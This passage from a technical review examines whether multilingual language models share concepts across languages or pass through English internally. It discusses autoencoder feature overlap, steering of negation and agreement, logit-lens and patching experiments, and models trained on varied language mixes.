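To see how much the probes depended on shared features, the team set those features to zero. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual features lowered the probes' average accuracy for Llama 3 to 61%. Removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered it to 67%, so the other three-quarters accounted for just six more points. The second result is better evidence of wide sharing, because the full set would include a feature that only French and Italian share. The team did not measure the effect of removing the same number of language-specific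 features.

These results fit only part of Brinkmann and colleagues' hypothesis that mastering one language first helps a model share abstractions. If balanced training kept features apart, Aya should show less overlap than Llama 3, but the two models showed about the same overlap for most concepts. The team also expected real languages to share features far more than the cloned English in Schäfer and colleagues' *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024). But that study also covered English and French, and the link between better performance and better-aligned representations was less evident for that pair than for the clones. The hypothesis remains plausible, but testing it means training models on other language mixes rather than comparing two finished ones.

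### Changing a translation through one feature

A feature that influences a probe may not influence what the model writes, so Brinkmann and colleagues also intervened during translation. While the model translated between English, French and German, they fixed a single feature at a multiple of its highest value in 20 million tokens of multilingual web text. They left the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place, so the edit changed only the chosen feature. They then used a probe on the finished translation to check whether, for example, present tense had become past.

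Changing one feature was often enough to change tense, gender or number, and the other concepts rarely changed along with it. For some concepts, though, a single feature often failed. The team chose the features by hand for how interpretable they looked. They also had to tune the strength of the intervention separately for each concept and language, which may mean that the model uses the same feature somewhat differently in each language. Some interventions did nothing, and others produced broken text. The overlap figures cover 23 languages, but the main translation results come from three closely related European ones.

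*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence about output without pushing a feature to extreme values. It multiplies the feature most important for producing plural verbs by the model's output matrix to see which tokens the feature makes more likely. The top 100 include Portuguese *são* and French *sont* ("they are") and Italian *hanno* ("they have").

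### Negation

Languages express "not" in different ways. English puts it after an auxiliary verb, French puts *ne* and *pas* on either side of the verb, and Vietnamese and Chinese put a particle before the verb. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied how six models handle negation when translating: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two of Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

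They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". For each language they averaged the difference between the model's internal vectors over 150 pairs, which gives a direction $d$ pointing from affirmative to negative. During translation they added this direction to the vectors of the source sentence:

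$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{\text{neg},i} - h_{\text{pos},i}\big), \qquad h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ should insert a negation, and a negative $\alpha$ should remove one. An attempt counted as a flip only if the translation changed polarity, was in the requested language, didn't degenerate, and kept the rest of the meaning.

The negation direction from English worked in all four languages. Across the six models, it inserted a negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed one in 77% to 99%. In the two larger Gemma models and Qwen3.5-9B, the rates in French, Vietnamese and Chinese were 88% or higher. Random directions of the same length never inserted a negation and removed one in at most 8% of cases. The directions from the four languages were also similar, with cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

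The English directions also worked on longer sentences adapted from a standard translation benchmark. The table shows the percentage of successful flips for the three models tested on these sentences.

| Sentence language | Change | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | Negation inserted | 92.5 | 88.3 | 58.4 |
| Vietnamese | Negation removed | 99.5 | 97.6 | 65.0 |
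| French | Negation inserted | 94.0 | 88.4 | 66.7 |
| French | Negation removed | 99.5 | 98.6 | 94.9 |
| Chinese | Negation inserted | 95.4 | 84.2 | 62.6 |
| Chinese | Negation removed | 99.0 | 98.0 | 86.5 |

Every rate was above 85% for shorter sentences in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which the team hadn't used to find the directions. A single autoencoder feature did about as well as the full direction in Gemma and Qwen, and somewhat worse in Llama. The direction also seems to carry meaning beyond the word "not". The models had translated 44 negated Chinese sentences with words such as "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them.

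French directions transferred less well. They inserted a negation into Vietnamese sentences only 45% to 81% of the time, and in Llama they removed one from English sentences 43% of the time. The method may explain part of this, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer and token position that worked best for English and used them for every language. One of the two candidate positions was the first token of the negated verb. At that token in French, a model has processed *ne* but not *pas*, whereas in the other three languages the whole negation comes before the verb.

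Nguyen and colleagues say their result contrasts with that of Brinkmann and colleagues, who they say found weak sharing for negation. Brinkmann and colleagues themselves say only that negation ("negative polarity") is one of the few concepts on which Llama 3 and Aya differ. Both results could be right, because they measure different things. If two languages shared one powerful negation feature and differed in the other 31 on their lists, their overlap would be 1 in 63, less than 2%, yet steering the shared feature could flip sentences in both. Nguyen and colleagues also limited each language to one way of saying "not", while the treebank sentences contain whatever negative words their writers used. Low overlap on a list of 32 is therefore weak evidence against sharing, and a successful flip doesn't show that the languages share most of their negation features.

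### Agreement in more languages

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided autoencoders altogether. They studied four models and 15 languages, with three constructions: verbs agreeing with their subjects, pronouns agreeing in gender with a name, and questions like "I know what she saw". For each language, a training procedure looked for a single direction $a$ (of length 1) that controls the model's choice. The team then swapped only the part of the vector along that direction:

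$$b' = b + \big(s\cdot a - b\cdot a\big)\,a$$

Here $b$ is the vector from the sentence the model is processing, and $s$ is the vector from its counterpart, for example the same sentence with "men" in place of "man". The swap doesn't change the rest of $b$, so it is more precise than patching a whole state.

For every construction and model, a direction learned in one language worked in others well above control levels, though less well the more the two languages differed in grammar. Boguraev and colleagues also looked for hub languages, meaning those where directions transfer well both to and from other languages. In mGPT, a model trained on 61 languages, a language's strength as a hub correlated with how typical its grammar is of the sample (0.59, 0.85 and 0.75 for the three constructions). It correlated less with the amount of training text (0.23, 0.72 and 0.20), so having the most text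 doesn't seem to be enough to make a language a hub. These correlations rest on 7 to 13 languages, though, and 12 of the 15 in the study are Indo-European, which makes a European grammar look typical.

The probes used to look for shared features don't work in some languages. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect verb agreement in 17 languages, using the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B. In Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Urdu, the probes did no better than guessing, even when trained and tested on the same language. These four are among the five languages whose grammar differs most from the rest of the sample. Across all 17 languages, probes seemed to transfer worse the more two languages differed, with a correlation of −0.66. Without those four, the correlation weakened to −0.47. Rahbar doesn't attribute the change to bad probes, because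 removing those languages also narrows the range of grammars. But a weak transfer score for Turkish can't show that the model has separate Turkish features if the probe fails even when trained on Turkish.

Steering gave a clearer result. Adding a language's own agreement direction raised the model's preference for the correct sentence by an average of 6.21 nats (units of log-probability) compared with adding a random direction. Directions from other languages raised it by 2.85 nats and had a larger effect than random ones in 223 of 272 pairs. This model's representation of agreement is therefore partly shared across languages.

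### An autoencoder trained on English

The dictionary's mostly English training text could have inflated the overlap that Brinkmann and colleagues measured. The 32 features listed for Turkish can only come from that dictionary. If the dictionary learned few features specific to Turkish, the list would fill up with features that are also useful for English, and the two languages would appear to share more than they do.

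Their own check of the dictionary suggests that this is a reasonable worry. They replaced Llama 3's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{zero}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{zero}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the swap did no harm, and 0 means that it did as much harm as setting the vectors to zero. English scored 0.926 and French 0.929, but Finnish scored 0.858, Turkish 0.852 and Chinese 0.812. The dictionary therefore misses twice as much in Turkish as in English, and even more in Chinese.

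The problem may lie in the model as well as the dictionary. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that features are less active in languages with less training data, and suggests that the model itself has weaker representations for these languages. A matched comparison can help separate the two explanations. In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each pair shared the same architecture and settings, but one autoencoder was trained only on English and the other on many languages. They used each autoencoder to steer which language a model writes in. In Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual version was better on every measure of language control and text quality. In Llama-3.1-8B, the differences were smaller but mostly favored the multilingual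 version.

Since Brinkmann and colleagues also used a Llama model, the effect on their results may be modest. Choosing an output language is also a different task from marking the plural. Al Ghussin and colleagues argue that English-only training weakens both language-specific features and the structure languages share, so Brinkmann and colleagues may have underestimated the overlap. A next step would be to retrain Brinkmann and colleagues' autoencoder on balanced text and count the overlap again.

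The critique doesn't apply to all of the evidence. Neither Boguraev and colleagues nor Rahbar used an autoencoder, and most of the negation experiments used averaged directions.

### Features that recur without doing anything

A feature can also turn up in many languages without the model depending on it. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make a model start translating when asked. They tested four combinations of source, target and instruction language, one of them without English. In each of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, 22 features recurred in all four combinations.

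They then doubled each feature, or set it to zero, and scored the translations automatically. Only one feature in each model behaved as expected, improving translations when doubled and harming them when set to zero. It did so in all 23 language combinations they tried in Gemma 2, and in nearly all in Gemma 3. The other 21 features had small or inconsistent effects. They may still matter as a group, since the team tested them one at a time.

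This is a reason for some caution about the overlap figures, though Brinkmann and colleagues selected features by their effect on a probe, which is a stricter requirement than frequent activity. A strong effect on the probe didn't always carry over to the model's output, so the share of features that languages have in common is probably higher than the share that serves the same function in each. However, although Google trained the Gemma 2 autoencoder mainly on English text, it still contained a feature that worked across all those languages.

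An intervention can change a model's answer without showing how the model normally produces it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes a counterexample in which a direction has two parts. The first part varies with the concept, but later layers don't use it. Later layers do use the second part, but it is normally inactive. Patching along the combined direction carries the signal from the first part into the second, which changes the answer by a route the model never uses on its own. Such a direction might flip sentences in several languages without being part of how the model handles any of them. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask for further tests, such as checks for alternative pathways, before calling a feature part of the model's mechanism.

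### Why steering across languages doesn't show neutrality

Even if all these worries are unfounded and the English direction for a concept steers every other language perfectly, high transfer rates can't show whether a model is neutral or English-biased. A completely English-biased model would have the same high rates as a neutral one, because it would process every language with English's features.

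The working tests above suggest that lopsided transfer would be more informative, but it should be interpreted carefully. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that it was easier to push a model into writing English than out of it in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction had a consistent advantage. The paper examines the choice of output language, not grammar, but it shows that steering can work in both directions and still favour English.

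Steering experiments may miss English bias because they mostly use sentences on which the languages agree, such as those with the plurals *evler* and "houses". In Brinkmann and colleagues' gender items, a person's name decides between "he" and "she", *il* and *elle*, or *er* and *sie*. English makes this distinction too, but it doesn't give gender to nouns like "magazine" and "book", as Russian does, so a feature limited to English's distinctions would fail on those nouns. Their Turkish items pair a plural subject (*hemşireler*, "nurses") with the plural verb form *değiller*. Turkish speakers can equally well use the singular *değil* after a plural subject, so these items partly assume the English rule.

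The negation study has the same gap. Chinese negates habits, wishes and states with *bù*, and usually negates completed events with *méi*. Vietnamese has a separate word, *chưa*, for "not yet". Nguyen and colleagues left *méi* and *chưa* out of their short sentences to keep the comparison clean, which is sensible for a study of what languages share. Some of the longer Chinese sentences contain *méi*, but the models translated them into English, where both *bù* and *méi* become "not". A model that had merged the two Chinese negations into one English-like concept could have scored as well as one that kept them separate.

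Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method. English has singular and plural, while Arabic also has a dual for exactly two. Moving a number direction from English to Arabic might work less well because of the dual. Their scores could detect that drop, but couldn't show whether the model has a dual category or has fitted Arabic into the two categories of English.

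## Do models pass through English before producing another language?

A model with shared features could represent "flower" in a form that belongs to no language, or it could turn everything into English, work there and translate the result. In the second case English would be its pivot language, a language whose words or representations a model passes through while working in another. Most of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which shows English words in the middle layers of English-centred models. It is harder to establish whether those words are steps in the computation or only the nearest labels for something else.

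### English words in the middle layers

When Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues wrote *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), they knew of no earlier empirical test of this question. They applied the lens to Meta's Llama 2 models, using prompts whose one obvious answer is a single token. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives *fleur* ("flower") and an open quotation mark, so the next token should be the Chinese character for "flower". Other prompts asked the model to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. At every layer, the team measured the probability of the correct Chinese word and of its English counterpart.

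In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose steeply and fell again, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. When the largest model, which has 80 layers, translated into Chinese, the lens spread its predictions almost evenly over the whole vocabulary up to layer 40. From layer 41 to 70 it concentrated on a few tokens, with the English word ahead, and from layer 71 the Chinese word led. French, German and Russian gave similar results, as did a first check on another model, Mistral-7B.

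In the repetition task, where the model only had to copy a word, the probability of Chinese rose as early as that of English. In the other three languages, English still rose first. All the Chinese words the team chose are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The result fits the lens's bias toward languages with whole-word tokens, and Wendler and colleagues conclude that the detour through English seems smaller where a language has its own tokens.

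Prompts with a single correct word are also very different from ordinary writing. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four open models write 720 sentences each, in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For every word a model wrote, they checked whether the English equivalent had appeared under the lens. The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret because no Mandarin word is spelled like an English one, whereas the Dutch word *water* would look English at every layer.

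| Model | Training languages, as the study counts them | Mandarin words whose English equivalent appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The share of words that go through English falls as the number of training languages rises, though Aya is also the only one of the four models with Mandarin among its main training languages. The number of languages can't explain all the differences, because Mixtral's words went through English more often than Llama's in French (63% against 57%) and German (71% against 58%), although both models had these among their main training languages.

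Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom did in Llama and Aya. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English word appeared before *du* or *le*. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote *kweken* ("to grow"). The test itself may explain part of the difference, since French *du* merges "of" and "the" and has no single English equivalent to find. But Dutch *en* simply means "and", and it didn't go through English either. The English words seen through the lens are therefore better evidence about vocabulary than about grammar, and they don't show that a model builds a French or Dutch sentence with English syntax.

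Schut and colleagues also tried steering models toward 72 target words, such as "animal" and "thermodynamics". For each word, they built a direction from sentences in one language and added it to the model's activations while the model wrote in another. A second direction kept the output in the right language. A trial succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and stayed coherent. Directions built from English generally worked best, even better than those built from the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that all the languages should have worked about equally well if the concept space were universal.

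That argument assumes the model represents each language's words equally cleanly. In Llama, the target words average 1.39 tokens in English and between 2.03 and 2.12 in French, Dutch and German, so an English direction comes from words split into fewer tokens. The model was also trained on far more English. English sentences might therefore give the cleanest sample of a language-neutral concept, and the experiment can't distinguish that possibility from the concept itself being English.

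### Concepts that lie close to English words

Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama 2 translates into English. They measured how much of a middle-layer vector $h$ has anything to do with output tokens, a quantity they call token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h,u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{t,t'}\cos^2(u_t,u_{t'})}$$

Here $u_t$ is the output matrix's row for token $t$, and $v$ is the number of tokens. The numerator measures how closely $h$ lines up with the token rows on average, and the denominator measures how closely those rows line up with one another. In the largest model, $E$ stayed at about 20% through the whole English phase and rose to about 30% only after layer 70, when Chinese took over. So during the English phase, most of the vector pointed in directions that barely affect the next token and that the lens can't detect. Wendler and colleagues suggest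 that the middle layers hold concepts, which lie nearer to English words than to others because the model was trained on so much English. This would make English a pivot for meaning but not for words.

Wendler and colleagues chose not to use the tuned lens, a more elaborate version of the logit lens that adds a trained correction at each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction. They rejected it because the training would remove the signal they were looking for, by turning an English-like state into the Chinese word that the model finally outputs. Their reason is sound, but it means that how English the middle layers look depends partly on which lens is used.

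Patching tests this without decoding the model's intermediate vectors into words. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts with different words and different languages, such as "book" from German into Italian and "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs. The model still wrote the Chinese word for "lemon" when they copied the vector at any layer up to 11. At layers 12 to 16 it wrote *limone*, Italian for "lemon", and at later layers it wrote *libro*, Italian for "book". The output language therefore enters this vector before the concept does, and the two can vary separately.

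Two accounts fit that result. The model might represent the concept independently of language, or it might keep a German "book" and a Dutch "book" apart and have a separate route for each pair of languages. To decide between them, the team took one concept from five prompts with different input and output languages, averaged the vectors at the word to be translated, and put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each vector is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average keeps the concept:

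$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\big) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

The model translated a concept averaged across languages better than one taken from a single prompt, which would be surprising if concept and language were inseparable. Averaging over different example words in the same languages did not improve translation. The gain from averaging across languages also appeared in six other models, including Aya 23 8B and Llama 3 8B. In a further test, the model defined an averaged concept about as well as it did from an ordinary prompt.

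None of the five source prompts contained English, so the averaged concept can't have picked up its content from English words in them. But the test is strong evidence only against separate concepts for each language. As with steering, a model that used the same English-shaped representation for all five languages would also pass, because averaging five noisy copies of it would improve the translation too. The test also used simple, picturable words. Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't test language-specific concepts such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. English influence should be easiest to see in such concepts.

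*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) offers a broader version of the same idea, named after a neuroscience theory that the brain has a central store of meaning. It proposes that a model places inputs with similar meanings close together in its middle layers, whatever their form, and that the lens then shows them in the dominant training language. The paper reports similar behaviour in LLaVA, which takes images as input, and SALMONN, which takes audio. A picture isn't in any language, so if the lens shows English words for one, the model can't have translated them from another language. The words are more plausibly labels for a representation whose nearest vocabulary is English. The paper also reports that interventions using English text change what a model does with input in other languages. According to Schut and colleagues, though, steering with English in that paper worked only as well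 as steering with the target language, or slightly better, a smaller advantage than in their own experiments.

In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared concepts coexist with a bias toward English. When the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, it uses largely the same features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite. A separate group of features tracks the language. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 are active in all three languages, but only 10 have much influence on the answer in all three. Swapping in "synonym" features from an English prompt makes the model produce a suitable synonym in each language, although these features must be set to about six times their normal strength.

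English has a more direct route to the output in this model. The shared features for "say something meaning large" raise the probability of English "large" or "big" more strongly than that of the French or Chinese words, which depend more on language-specific features. An English quotation mark barely promotes the English word directly and mostly switches off features that would suppress it, so the model writes the English word by default. The step from "small" to "large" happens in features that serve all three languages. The bias is therefore in how concepts become words, and it could exist even if the concepts themselves were neutral.

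### When the output language enters

Qian and Scherrer (2026) also use the word "default" in *Language Defaults Before Content*, where they tried to locate the language and the content of a translation at particular layers. Their main model was Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They looked for passages that the model translates well from, for example, Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. Using the same passage in both keeps the content constant while the languages change. They then took the vector at the last token of the successful prompt and put it into the failing run, one layer at a time.

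Such a vector may carry both the content and the output language, so Qian and Scherrer compared four kinds of donor (the source of what they inserted).

| Donor | What goes into the failing run | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The vector from the good translation of the same passage | The passage's content and the output language |
| Shuffled | The vector from the good translation of a different passage | The output language, with the wrong content |
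| Mean | The average over all the good runs, rescaled to normal length | The output language, with the content averaged out |
| Mean difference | The average good vector minus the average bad one, added to the run's own vector | A shift in language that leaves the run's own content in place |

If all four donors have the same effect, the passage can't be responsible, because only the first donor contains it. If the matched donor does better than the others, content must be transferring from the donor.

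At layer 16, all four donors had the same effect, and a vector from a random passage worked as well as one from the right passage. Between layers 15 and 16, the patched output became much more similar to the correct English translation, as measured by chrF++, which scores overlapping character sequences on a 100-point scale. The matched donor's gain rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points, the shuffled donor's from 7.8 to 28.5, and the other two donors' by about as much. In each of the six pairs of directions behind these numbers, 68% to 94% of the outputs were in English.

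Content appeared one layer later. The test for it used pairs of translation directions with the same target language, so that a patch couldn't change the language. At layer 17, the matched donor improved the translations by 1.79 points, and the shuffled donor made them worse by 2.35. Distinctions between closely related target languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian, appeared only around layer 24. The order was the same in two other models, but at different depths.

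| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The first two stages are less distinct in Llama because the effect built up over layers 10 to 13 instead of jumping at one layer, and the matched donor was already slightly ahead at layer 13.

Qian and Scherrer describe the first stage as a default English signal, but the result for Gemma doesn't show that this signal is present when the model is translating into Russian. In all six pairs behind the result, the donor vector came from a prompt that asked for English. When such a vector makes the model write English, it shows only the layer at which that request takes effect. One pair, Kashmiri and Hindi, also supplied 500 of the 980 passages.

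In nine other pairs, the donor's target language was not English. In most of these, the output switched to the donor's language only at layers 22 to 24, and less often. The switch succeeded for 44% of passages when the donor's target was Chinese and the failing run's was Khmer, but for only 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. The pairs that switched early were those whose donor targeted a widely used Latin-script language, though German is the only target on the list besides English that clearly fits that description. Dumas and colleagues' Italian result in Llama 2 also fits, since Italian entered the vector before the concept did, with no English in either prompt. The early signal may therefore mark widely used Latin-script languages, or it may appear because the model settles on an output language sooner when it handles that language well.

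Better evidence for an English default would be English appearing in runs that were never meant to produce it. Qian and Scherrer looked for this with the logit lens, which needs no donor. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, the probability of English function words rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. The model did pass through English vocabulary, but the source text was also English, so some of those words could have been carried over from it. The patches also had their full effect by layer 16, when the probability was still only 1.2%, so the lens and the patches may be picking up different things.

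When Gemma translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic characters stayed at 5% to 10% until layer 23, then jumped to 38% at layer 24 and reached 97% by layer 33. This supports the claim that non-Latin target languages appear in late layers. The evidence is weaker for related languages, because patching at layer 24 seldom switched the output. The patch changes only one vector as the model begins to write, and the prompt still contains the original target language's name and five example translations, which could switch the output back. Qian and Scherrer caution that a failed patch doesn't show that a signal is missing from the model.

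They also tried to reproduce the English signal with sparse autoencoder features, but couldn't. Gemma's 50 most relevant features accounted for only about half of the direction that switches the output to English at layers 15 and 16, compared with about 80% at layer 13. Adding or removing hand-checked features left the share of English output at its normal 0% to 5%, while the full vectors raised it to between 76% and 97%. A study that relies on such features could therefore miss a strong pull toward English.

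### Latin script and other intermediate languages

Some of what looks like English in the middle layers may be Latin spelling. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite Malayalam words in other scripts, which changes the letters but not the language. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the lens showed the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" in layers 20 to 40, before the Devanagari characters appeared. Together they spell *kaduva*, the Malayalam word in Latin letters, whereas an English pivot should have produced "tiger".

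Such romanised forms also appeared in the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B for all five scripts tested: Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek. They were more common here than in earlier work on translating, repeating or completing words, which makes sense because converting a word to another script depends on its sound. The lens is weakest with these scripts. Newer tokenisers such as Llama 3's break Devanagari into fragments smaller than a character, so a state that represents the right Hindi word may have no readable token near it, even though the word's Latin spelling does.

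The team then used steering and patching. From Hindi and Arabic sentences in both scripts, they computed a single direction from non-Latin to Latin writing. Steering with this direction made the models write Latin script even in languages not used to compute it, including ones written in Cyrillic, Greek and Thai. Steering in the opposite direction had no consistent target script, and sometimes pushed Polish toward Cyrillic, Indonesian toward Thai script and French toward Arabic script. Gurgurov and colleagues interpret Latin as the broad base from which models branch off to other scripts.

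Patching individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, gave a matching result. Copying the states of five heads in the later layers was enough to turn romanised Hindi output into Devanagari every time, provided that the patch stayed in place throughout. The team found no comparable set of heads for the switch to Latin script. Within Hindi and Arabic, steering from Latin script to the native one was easier than the reverse. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which models fall back on Latin script, but people usually write both languages in their native scripts, so those may be the defaults for these languages.

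A model trained on a more balanced mix of languages might pass through several of them instead of one. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) applied the lens to Aya-23-8B on 54 translation tasks between 13 languages, and compared it with Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Llama 2 further trained on Chinese. When Aya translated from English into Chinese, words from several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target language. Llama showed mostly English until the last layers. The two models' probabilities differed significantly for 8 of the 13 languages.

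English was still the strongest language in Aya's middle layers, so balanced training seems to weaken the bias toward English without removing it. The Japanese words also need some caution because Chinese and Japanese share many characters. The word lists were built to limit overlap, but the lens can't show which language a shared token belongs to. In all three models, the language that a model was about to write affected the middle layers more than the language it was reading. Using a language as the target changed the results significantly for 12 of the 13 languages, while using it as the source did so for only 7. The version of Llama 2 with extra Chinese showed mostly Chinese, which suggests that the language in the middle layers depends on the mix of languages in the training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer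 Transcoders*, found that a shared space with the same structure forms even in models trained without any English.

### Does the language in the middle layers affect the answers?

If a model works best in one language, keeping its middle layers in that language should improve its answers. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested this on Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and LLM-jp-3, a Japanese model, with translation questions and questions about the culture and geography of different countries. The researchers tried to disturb the middle layers by adding long passages about Japan, China or the English-speaking world, in varying amounts. They used the lens to find the most probable language at each layer, and scored how much a model's predictions shifted when it left that language. A low score means that the latent language, the paper's term for the language a model uses internally, is steady.

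The paper concludes that models don't always need a steady latent language to perform well, because they adjust to the target language near the final layers. The correlations on the culture questions are too unstable to show much more. The hypothesis predicts a negative correlation between the score and accuracy, but for English questions with added English text, the correlation was −0.97 for LLM-jp-3 and +0.98 for Gemma 3. Each correlation rests on five points, and Gemma's five scores all round to 0.02, so its correlation reflects differences too small to matter. Qwen and Gemma answered at most 2% of the Japanese and Chinese questions correctly, so there was hardly any variation in accuracy to explain. Longer added passages could also lower accuracy by making the question harder to find, regardless of their effect on the latent language.

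The evidence is stronger when researchers compare individual questions. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined three language-understanding tasks in 24 languages other than English. When a model answered a question wrongly, its middle-layer representations tended to be less aligned with its representations of the same question in English. Copying in the activations from the English version could correct the answer, which the team takes as causal evidence that alignment with English matters for getting the answer right.

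Being close to English does seem to help such a model, but the patch may work simply by carrying over the answer, as it did in Qian and Scherrer's reading-comprehension experiment. They chose multiple-choice questions that Gemma got wrong in one language and right in another, and patched the successful run into the failing one. Accuracy rose from 22% with the patch at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. The patched run chose the same option as the successful run in 30% of cases at layer 16 and 80% at layer 17. If the successful run has already computed the right option by the patched layer, the patch can correct the answer without improving how the model understands the question.

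The gain wasn't specific to English either. Only 373 of the 943 questions had an English donor, and the others had donors in Chinese, Hindi, Russian or Swedish. Even if every English donor had worked perfectly and the rest had done no better than chance, accuracy would have reached only about 55%, so Qian and Scherrer's donors in other languages must have worked too. English may be a useful donor mainly because these models answer correctly most often in English.

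## Does the shared space stay the same when English no longer dominates training?

English is usually the largest language in a model's training data and the one in which the model answers best. Studies of already trained English-centred models therefore can't easily separate the effect of English from that of having the most text. Separating them requires models that differ in little besides their training languages. Harrasse and colleagues trained a set of these, and other teams have examined models centred on Japanese or Chinese. The language that shows up in a model's middle layers depends on the training data. However, shared middle layers form even when the training data contains no English, and English keeps one advantage when it is the smaller language.

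### Models with 90%, 20% and no English

Harrasse and colleagues trained five models on different mixes of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. In four models, English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the training text, and the other languages split the rest equally. The fifth model had no English and equal parts of the other four languages. All five have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The team trained their tokeniser on equal amounts of all five languages, so differences between the models should come from the training mix rather than the vocabulary.

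To find features, the team trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model. Besides its attention heads, a transformer layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe steps in the computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

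$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell\le\ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell'}\,z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the input to the MLP in layer $\ell$, $z_\ell$ holds the feature activations (ReLU turns negative values into zero), and $\hat m_{\ell'}$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell'$. The $W$ terms are learned weights and the $b$ terms are learned constants. The team trained the transcoders on activations sampled equally from the languages, which avoids the skew of Brinkmann and colleagues' dictionary, which was trained mostly on English.

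They then gave each feature a multilingual score. They took short sequences of text, balanced across the five languages, and counted the sequences in each language $l$ in which the feature was active at least once, $A_l$. The score is the entropy of these counts, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$p_l = \frac{A_l}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

A feature that is active in 200 sequences of each of the five languages has $p_l = 0.2$ for every language and scores 1. If it is active in 600 English sequences and 100 of each other language, the sum is $0.6\ln 0.6 + 4 \times 0.1\ln 0.1 = -1.23$. Dividing by $\ln 5 = 1.61$ and changing the sign gives a score of 0.76.

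| Active sequences (English, German, French, Arabic, Chinese) | Score |
|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 1 |
| 600, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.76 |
| 500, 500, 0, 0, 0 | 0.43 |
| 1000, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

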